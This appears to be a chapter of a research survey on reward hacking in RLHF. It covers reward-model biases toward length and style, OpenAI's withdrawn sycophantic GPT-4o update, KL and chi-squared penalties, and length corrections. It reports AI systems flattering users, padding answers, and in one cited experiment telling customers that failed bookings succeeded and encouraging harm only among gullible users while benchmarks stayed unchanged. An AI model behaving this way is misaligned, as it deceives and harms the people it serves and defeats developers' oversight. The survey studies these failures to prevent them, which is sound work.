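| Reward model | Average size over ten models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 |
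| DeBERTa | 0.10 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |

Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style. This share is around 1% on average and 14% for the largest correlation in the table, 0.37.

All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, so they weren't simply favouring the language model they were built from. Skywork-Qwen-8B is built from Qwen3-8B, but its rewards correlated at only 0.06 with that model's style. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn the styles common in their training data, where the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families are all well represented.

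Quality could also explain some of the pattern. Qwen2.5-7B is a newer model than Llama 2 7B, and answers that resemble its writing may be better. The correlations also pool answers to different prompts, and pooling inflated the correlations in the same researchers' earlier work on length.

They did not train a policy on these rewards, but warn that a policy may collect extra reward if its reward model favours the style of the language model the policy started from. A KL penalty would do little to prevent this, because the reference model already assigns high probability to the favoured answers.

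## April 2025: OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

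OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to the longer post, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### OpenAI's account of the cause

In its post of 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later post was more specific and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

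OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not claim that the thumbs data alone caused the problem, and neither post reports an experiment that removed one change at a time.

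The explanation is plausible, because changing how the rewards are weighted can make the combined reward favor flattery. In an example with invented numbers, the primary reward scores flattering answers half a point below plain ones, and the thumbs reward scores them one point above. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the weight, flattering answers score 0.35 points lower overall, and at β = 0.1 a policy that starts with 10% flattering answers ends with 0.3%. If it has half the weight, they score 0.25 points higher, and their share rises to 58% at a divergence of only 0.7 nats from the starting policy, even though the primary reward still scores flattery lower.

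Neither post mentions a KL penalty or any other limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI may have used a strong penalty, a weak one or none, so the episode cannot show whether such a penalty prevents flattery.

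### How the update passed review

The episode is better evidence of how fluent flattery gets through a review. OpenAI had tested the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. A policy that wrote "These These These" would have failed all of these checks.

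The A/B tests measured usage, side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update had just added a reward based on the same kind of clicks, so the tests were not independent of the training. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to get those clicks will also do well in the tests.

Only OpenAI's expert testers gave any warning. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because its numbers were good, and afterwards called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

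### Why users' ratings differ from hired raters'

Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, so they have more reason to want agreement than hired raters, who usually judge answers to somebody else's question. An employer can also train hired raters and tell them what to check. Even the hired raters whose choices Sharma and colleagues analysed had a mild preference for agreement.

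*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out other weaknesses of user feedback. Users may rate an answer before its consequences appear. Someone told that boiling an egg for four minutes gives a firm yolk can click thumbs-up before cutting the egg open and finding it runny. Users also can't see everything a chatbot does, so they may not know whether a booking went through.

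A model also has a lot of information about the user from their conversation, but it normally has none about the annotator who will score its answer. Training on users' clicks can therefore teach it which tactics work on which users, while training on annotators' scores can teach it only tactics that work on annotators in general. The difference is smaller when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Anthropic's did for hh-rlhf. Developers still have good reasons to use clicks, which cost nothing to collect and show what customers like.

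### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had tested the effects of such training. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training, and generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Users told the chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or theft, asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, sought advice about trying something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics.

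Language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated thumbs-down, and trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from single labelled answers instead of pairs. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence when users wanted it to, and telling customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed harmful behaviour.

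Every simulated user in those runs rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the temptation setting with only 2% of users doing this. Those users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. It still learned to target the 2% when their backgrounds didn't say they were gullible.

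Most of these behaviours were rare in the starting model, so they are a less clear case of an in-distribution exploit than extra length. The average divergence could still stay low if the trained model targeted them at a small share of conversations. Suppose the starting model encourages drug use once in 20,000 such conversations. If the trained model does so every time, this adds about 10 nats in each of them, but if they are 2% of all conversations, the overall average rises by only 0.2 nats. A KL penalty would still apply to the full 10 nats in each affected conversation, so a large enough β could prevent the behaviour. But a developer who watched only the average would probably miss it.

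Published sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often failed to detect the behaviour too. Scores often didn't change after training, and with 2% of users vulnerable they matched the starting model's. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the chatbot from lying, but it learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

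The experiment had no human users, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of its four settings was unrealistic. It shows what this kind of training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but it didn't measure how many real users do.

### What people think of sycophantic advice

Experiments have tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers, though without training a model on their ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, for a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

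In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to be non-sycophantic.

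The table gives the change in average ratings with the sycophantic replies, relative to the non-sycophantic ones. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +62% | −28% | +9% |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +43% | −21% | +15% |
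| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more willing to return for similar advice. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Some described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Participants thought less of a reply when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply influenced their judgment just as much.

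The preference for sycophantic answers was fairly small, about half a point out of seven in the live chats. But training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour, and users' ratings did not reflect the harm to their judgment. Cheng and colleagues argue that optimising for immediate satisfaction has likely already made models more sycophantic.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore arise because people dislike criticism rather than because they like praise. The main outcomes were intentions that participants stated straight after the advice. Participants might judge the advice differently a month later, which is one reason to prefer the longer-term measures of satisfaction that OpenAI said it would adopt.

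### How developers measure sycophancy now

OpenAI reported sycophancy scores for its next major model in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The test used a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and might draw out a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

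These are OpenAI's own figures, and the company had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The model could do well on both the training score and the test while flattering users in some way that neither detects. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI also reports tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Anthropic mostly uses its own models as graders. In its automated audit, one Claude model plays a user over dozens of exchanges and another grades the transcript. Anthropic reports that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1. These figures are relative, so they don't show how often any of the models was sycophantic.

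Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives absolute rates of sycophancy from about 38,000 real conversations in March and April 2026. A Claude model judged 9% of them sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations that included such pushback. In a harder test, where the model had to continue conversations that an earlier Claude had handled sycophantically, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models, so the new training data may not be the cause.

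An outside test found much higher rates. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models from several developers 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 9%, because the researchers chose posts where endorsement was likely to be a mistake, used a different definition and tested older models. But it shows how much a sycophancy rate depends on the choice of questions, and developers choose the questions for most published figures. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company still ran most of its evaluations in-house as of September 2026.

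### Users who missed GPT-4o

A less sycophantic model can be less pleasant to talk to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and some users objected strongly. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of language models, describes complaints that GPT-4o had been personable and engaging while GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observes that people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model, and argues that companies should give them at least several months to switch.

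It's hard to tell from these complaints how many users felt this way or what they missed. The GPT-4o they wanted back was not the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn three months earlier, but it still scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5's fast model on OpenAI's sycophancy test. They may have valued its friendliness, its tendency to agree with them, or both.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone and endorsement separately. Endorsement affected both participants' judgments of the dispute and their ratings of the answer, while a warm, informal tone had no significant effect on either. This suggests that a developer could keep the friendliness and remove the undeserved approval. But participants read a single reply about an imagined dispute, whereas users had grown attached to GPT-4o over many conversations.

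Anthropic has found it difficult to make its models less sycophantic without also making them less warm. It gave its Claude 4.5 models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and measured how often they changed course appropriately. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributes these results to the trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

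## 2022 to 2026: tightening the penalty or changing the distance it measures

When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty in 2023, answers became much shorter on only one of three datasets, and scores from simulated judges fell on all three. Other researchers have since varied the penalty over a wider range, dropped it, or replaced KL divergence with another measure of distance. Limiting how far a model moves from the pretrained distribution clearly helps to prevent the worst outcomes, but there is little evidence that a better limit would remove padding or flattery and keep the improvements.

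### True reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the quality of a policy's answers changes as the policy moves away from its starting point. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90% of the pairs to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the policies scored on the gold-standard model.

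If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how soon the reward model's errors outweigh the gains. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, then found that it held up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

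The reinforcement learning curve peaks where d = e^(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d² = 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.3 moves it to 106 nats, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more optimisation. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower b and about the same a. Making the policy five times larger barely moved the peak.

The researchers then trained policies with several values of the KL coefficient β, and all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against divergence. A stronger penalty made a policy settle earlier on the curve, much as stopping training early would. At a given divergence, the penalised policies scored higher with the small reward model but no higher with the gold judge. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one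 policy size and one reward model size.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold score. Policies with a tighter divergence limit relied more on simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the relation between divergence and win rate, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Tightening the limit may therefore make easy exploits such as length a larger share of what the policy learns.

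### Two sweeps of the coefficient

*ODIN* (2024), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, tested how well various training settings limit length. Because automatic judges tend to favour long answers, the team compared the settings' win scores at the same average length. A win score is 50 plus the percentage of comparisons the trained model wins against the starting model, minus the percentage it loses.

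A larger β prevented excessive growth in length, but it also kept the policy closer to the starting model and lowered its win score. When the team capped the reward for each answer, changing β made little difference for policies whose answers were about as long as the starting model's. Tightening PPO's limit on each update worked somewhat better, raising the win score by around 2.5 points at the same length, but this pattern was less clear when the team also capped the reward. The team found no simple rule for choosing the settings.

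Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar test with a gold judge. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to get high scores from a judge built from Qwen3-14B, which scored answers from 0 to 9 without writing out its reasoning. The gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had also supplied the smaller judge's training labels. Without a penalty, the policy's score from the smaller judge rose while its score from the gold judge fell.

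The team then tried β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the policies, including the one without a penalty, showed similar reward hacking under the gold judge. Even the largest β may have been too small to matter, because with GRPO's rescaled rewards, doubling the length of an answer at β = 0.1 would subtract only about 0.03 points. The results don't show what a β of 1 would have done.

### Why padding and accuracy grow together

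A simple model with invented numbers shows why a stronger penalty tends to reduce improvements along with exploits. Suppose accuracy and padding vary independently among the reference model's answers, and the reward from each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty coefficient of β, the best policy gains 1/β points of reward from each, at a divergence of 1/β² nats from the reference model. Suppose also that readers value all the extra accuracy but find padding increasingly annoying, so that padding worth x points of reward lowers true quality by x²/4.

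| β | Divergence (nats) | Reward gained from accuracy | Reward gained from padding | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | +1.00 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

At every value of β, half of the reward gain comes from padding. With d = 1/β, the last column equals d · (1 − d/4), which has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues. It peaks at 4 nats, where the policy pads its answers as much as it improves them. Tuning β to reach this peak gives the best available compromise, but a reward unaffected by padding would have raised accuracy by 2.8 points at the same divergence, without harming the reader.

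Gao and colleagues derive a similar split for a reward that equals true quality plus independent random error. Optimisation then increases both quality and error, in proportion to their variances. They expect a similar result when length and quality have a common cause, such as how informative an answer is. Longer answers are then better on average among those the model already writes, but making an answer longer doesn't improve it. This kind of error reduces a, the initial slope of the curve, so it begins to waste optimisation long before the gold score peaks.

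They also considered collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model in each of k rounds. Under their assumptions, this raises the final gold score by b · d · log k but does not restore a. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, the team had seen policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

If accuracy were rarer than padding under the reference model, the penalty would hold it back more, and the split would be worse than in the table.

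### Rare answers with enormous scores

The penalty can also fail in a more extreme way. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treated the reward as the sum of true utility and an error, and studied the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential function of its size.

For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. The reference model then writes an answer scoring above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A policy that writes such answers once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains more than 10 points of average reward at a divergence of only 0.02 nats. A policy can get the same gain at a lower divergence by choosing rarer answers with higher scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily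 high average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, the policy's utility may be no higher than the reference model's.

The result is different for a light-tailed reward. If the reward exceeds t with probability e^−t, gaining 10 points in this way adds almost 10 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy's utility grows without limit as β falls towards zero. The penalty then leads to good outcomes despite the errors.

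They tested two open reward models and found rewards consistent with light tails, although one model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter model would score highly. A policy that wrote the best sequence in 1% of its answers would diverge by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

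Padding and flattery can spread without heavy tails. The favourable theorem guarantees more utility but doesn't rule them out, because in the accuracy and padding example both can grow without limit.

The theorem's independence requirement also fails in practice. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a bell curve and the reward model scores the best and worst answers exactly, but makes large errors that average zero on mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher rewards returns average utility to its starting value.

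### Chi-squared divergence

Another proposal replaces KL divergence with chi-squared (χ²) divergence. For a given answer, KL uses the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy makes it, while chi-squared uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average over the policy's answers of ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − 1

If a policy gives only answers from a class that the reference model produces with probability p, and keeps their relative probabilities the same, its chi-squared divergence from the reference model is 1/p − 1, while its KL divergence is ln(1/p).

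| How often the reference model writes such answers | KL divergence | Square root of χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| One in 10 | 2.3 | 3 |
| One in 100 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 |
| e^−200 | 200 | about 10^43 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this divergence to guarantee a minimum level of true reward. Their condition is that the reward used in training has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the reference model's answers. With each gain measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward, they prove that

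gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in training reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must be better than the reference model. A developer has to estimate r to use this result, since nobody can observe the true reward directly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the reference model checks its working in a tenth of its answers and flatters the user in an independent tenth. The reward model gives one point for each, but only the checking improves the answer, so r is 0.71. A policy that always flatters and changes nothing else gains 0.9 points, or 2.1 standard deviations of the training reward. The amount subtracted is also 2.1, so the guaranteed improvement is zero, which is correct. But the guaranteed improvement is also zero for a policy that always checks its working, even though its answers are better.

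No divergence that depends only on the two models' probabilities can distinguish these policies. Chi-squared can even penalize rare improvements more heavily, relative to common exploits, than KL does. Limiting a policy to a type of answer that the reference model writes once in 100 attempts gives twice the KL divergence of limiting it to a type written once in 10, but more than three times the square root of chi-squared.

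Laidlaw and colleagues also define reward hacking as a fall in true reward below the reference model's. By this definition, a policy that became both more accurate and more flattering would not be hacking its reward if it was better overall.

They tested the two divergences on a language model, using a large reward model for the true reward and a smaller one for the training reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

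| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Each penalty prevented a collapse. The difference between them is 0.13 points, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for chat. The larger reward model may also have some of the same biases as the smaller one.

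Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL regularisation is too weak to prevent overfitting when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to add chi-squared regularisation, which makes the policy more cautious where there is little data. Their guarantee requires single-policy concentrability, which roughly means that the data must cover the answers of the good policy to be matched, but not those of every possible policy.

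More caution about uncertain rewards should help when an answer's reward looks high only because few comparisons cover it. It is less relevant to length or agreement, which are common in the data. If raters choose longer answers 60% of the time, more caution won't turn that into a preference for short ones.

### Measuring something other than the answer's probability

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed penalising changes in an agent's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes care, small changes in the insulin dose at each step together pushed glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty on actions did little to prevent this, because each action was close to what the reference policy would have done. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy achieved a median true reward of −47.6 thousand, compared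 with −72.6 thousand for the reference policy and −74.8 thousand for the penalty on actions.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They could differ over a long conversation, where flattery might change what the user says next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter as developers train models on longer conversations and tasks with tools, but they didn't test this.

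Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured changes inside the network instead. They added up the absolute values of the numbers entering its final layer and subtracted the same sum for the numbers leaving it. This difference, which they call energy loss, grew during training and was especially large for answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their examples of hacking include fluent answers that are excessively redundant or cautious. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the maximum amount of information an answer can carry about its prompt.

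Their method, EPPO, subtracts a penalty from the reward based on how much the energy loss differs from the starting model's. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that EPPO won and lost on Llama 3 8B, as judged by GPT-4. The rest were ties.

| Opponent | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | AlpacaFarm | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 72–9 | 69–11 | 62–14 | 81–9 |
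| PPO without a KL penalty | 76–7 | 78–10 | 68–12 | 66–13 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 59–11 | 46–21 | 51–20 | 57–18 |

Unlike the chi-squared penalty, this one could treat two equally probable answers differently, for example if padding increased the energy loss and better reasoning did not. It is less clear whether it separates them reliably, because GPT-4 both identified the hacked answers and judged the results, and it tends to favour long, formatted answers itself. A useful change in behaviour might also alter the energy loss.

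### What the penalty can guarantee

The best argument for the KL penalty is that it limits the damage from any exploit, including ones the developers haven't thought of. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve among the reference model's answers, with standard deviation σ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that a policy with divergence K can gain at most

σ · √(2K)

in average quality. The same inequality limits how much a policy can lose, since a loss of quality is a gain in its negative. At 2 nats, the policy's average answer can be at most two standard deviations worse than before, whatever reward it was optimising. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general version, in which any light-tailed quantity can change only by a limited amount at a given divergence, and the limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

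This guarantee holds, but it is loose. If the quality of the reference model's answers follows a bell curve, an answer two standard deviations below average is about as bad as the worst 2%. The limit is much tighter for rare behaviour. On a single prompt, a policy with 2 nats of divergence can write a string that has probability e^−200 under the reference model in at most about 1% of its answers. The same divergence is enough to raise flattery from 10% of answers to about 95%.

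The guarantee also helps developers decide how much divergence to allow. *Revisiting scaling laws* recommends a limit of roughly log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A lower limit prevents improvements that the data could support, while a higher one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats. The largest dataset in the experiments had 300,000 comparisons, so its limit would be at most 12.6 nats.

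The theory assumes that each answer's true quality is independent of the others' and that the comparisons are either correct or randomly noisy. It therefore does not account for a shared bias, such as raters preferring longer answers regardless of quality. Collecting more comparisons would raise the recommended budget without removing this bias, so the policy could exploit it more.

### Training without a KL penalty

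Some recent training runs leave out the KL penalty, as Li and colleagues did for their mathematics models. Liu and colleagues left it out by default (β = 0) because adding it did not improve their results. They also trained some of the judges with reinforcement learning and no penalty, and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out data, usually after 100 to 200 steps.

PPO still limits the size of each update when β is zero. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty except in the experiment that tested it. PPO's own limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they couldn't explain why.

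The reported effects of removing the penalty vary widely. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the true reward collapse, while Liu and colleagues saw similar reward hacking with and without the penalty. In Miao and colleagues' dialogue tests, EPPO beat unpenalised PPO by a wider margin than it beat the fine-tuned starting model, which suggests that training without the KL penalty had made the answers worse. On summaries, EPPO's margin was wider against the starting model.

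Some of this disagreement probably comes from when training stops. If a penalty mainly makes a policy settle earlier on the same curve, removing it does a lot of damage in a long run but little in a run that developers stop at the right time. To find that time, they need a measure of quality that falls as the exploit grows. If they used a judge that gives higher scores to long, agreeable answers, those scores would lead them to keep training.

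## 2023 to 2026: correcting the reward, and biases that move when one is removed

The KL penalty can't distinguish padding from accuracy, but a corrected reward could depend on accuracy alone. Most attempts to correct the reward have started with length, the easiest bias to measure.

### Charging for length

The simplest repair subtracts a fixed amount for every token:

corrected reward = r − α · (number of tokens)

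If 100 extra tokens raise a reward model's score by 0.4 points without improving the answer, a per-token penalty α of 0.004 cancels the bonus. A smaller α still rewards padding, and a larger one rewards the policy for leaving things out. The right value may change during training, because the relation between score and length shifts as the policy's answers change. In *ODIN*'s experiments, a penalty of this kind raised the win score at a given length with both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm.

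A fixed penalty per token also rewards brevity in bad answers. Suppose two useless answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 300, each have a reward of 0. With α at 0.004, they score −0.4 and −1.2 after the penalty, so training favours the shorter one.

GR3, the method Li and colleagues used to keep Qwen3-8B's answers short, multiplies each answer's reward by a factor instead of subtracting a penalty. The factor gets smaller as the answer gets longer relative to the others in its GRPO group. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.80 for an answer half the group's average length and 0.57 for an answer 50% longer than average. Two good answers of these lengths, each with a reward of 1, would then score 0.80 and 0.57, while two useless answers with rewards of 0 would both stay at 0. The method doesn't work with negative rewards, because shrinking a negative reward toward 0 would raise it.

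Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard-Auto when trained with GR3 than with ordinary GRPO, and its answers were half as long. This is the best published result on length described here, and it suggests that most of the padding added nothing to the score.

### Taking length out of the reward model

*ODIN* proposes a way to remove the preference for length before reinforcement learning starts. Its reward model has two output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. The heads are trained so that the sum of their scores predicts which answer raters preferred. Extra training terms push the first head's score to rise with length, push the second head's correlation with length towards zero, and keep the two heads' weights at right angles. The developers then discard the first head and train the policy on the second.

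Suppose raters preferred a 300-token answer to a 100-token one. The length head might score the two answers 0.6 and 0.1, and the quality head might score them 0.5 and 0.7. The totals, 1.1 and 0.8, match the raters' choice, but the policy learns only from the quality scores, which favour the shorter answer.

The team trained the model on about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant project. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared policies trained on the quality head with policies that gave answers of similar length but were trained on an ordinary reward and a length penalty. They preferred the *ODIN* policies at all three lengths tested.

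The near-zero correlation overstates the change, though. Training computes it across a batch of answers, mostly to different prompts, whereas a policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. The quality head agreed with raters 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer of two answers and 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for an ordinary reward model. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. The figures imply that the quality head scored it higher in about 73% and the ordinary model in about 78%, so the correction reduced the preference for length but left it stronger than the raters' own.

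Other corrections let the bonus for each added token vary with the answer's length. A reward model might add half a point when an answer grows from 50 tokens to 150, but almost nothing when it grows from 450 to 550, and no single α fits both. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a method called FiMi-RM in *Bias fitting to mitigate length bias of reward model in RLHF*. It starts with an ordinary reward model, fits a small network that predicts the reward from length alone, and uses the resulting curve to correct the reward model. They report higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose answers with DPO and best-of-n.

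*Beyond reward hacking* (2025) takes a causal approach, which in principle covers any irrelevant feature. The reward for an answer should stay the same if only that feature changes. Real data rarely contain pairs of answers that differ only in this way, so the method adds a training term that discourages the reward model from representing, for example, short and long answers differently. The paper reports smaller biases towards length and sycophancy. But if longer answers in the data really are more informative, the added term can also remove some of the model's information about quality.

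### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Before the model produces its score, its network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the final hidden state. To find the part that encodes length, they:

- collect the hidden states for long correct solutions and for short correct solutions to the same problems
- subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, which gives a direction, p
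- remove from every new hidden state h the part that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p, and compute the score from what remains

If the score is a weighted sum of the hidden state h, with weights w, the correction subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from the reward. It is therefore a kind of length penalty based on the reward model's internal measure of verbosity, p·h, instead of the token count. The same method works for hedging, with pairs that differ only in the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

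The table shows the effect on the earlier tests with long correct solutions and hedged correct answers.

| Reward model | Prefers long correct solution, before → after | Accuracy lost to a hedge, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 points |
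| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 points |

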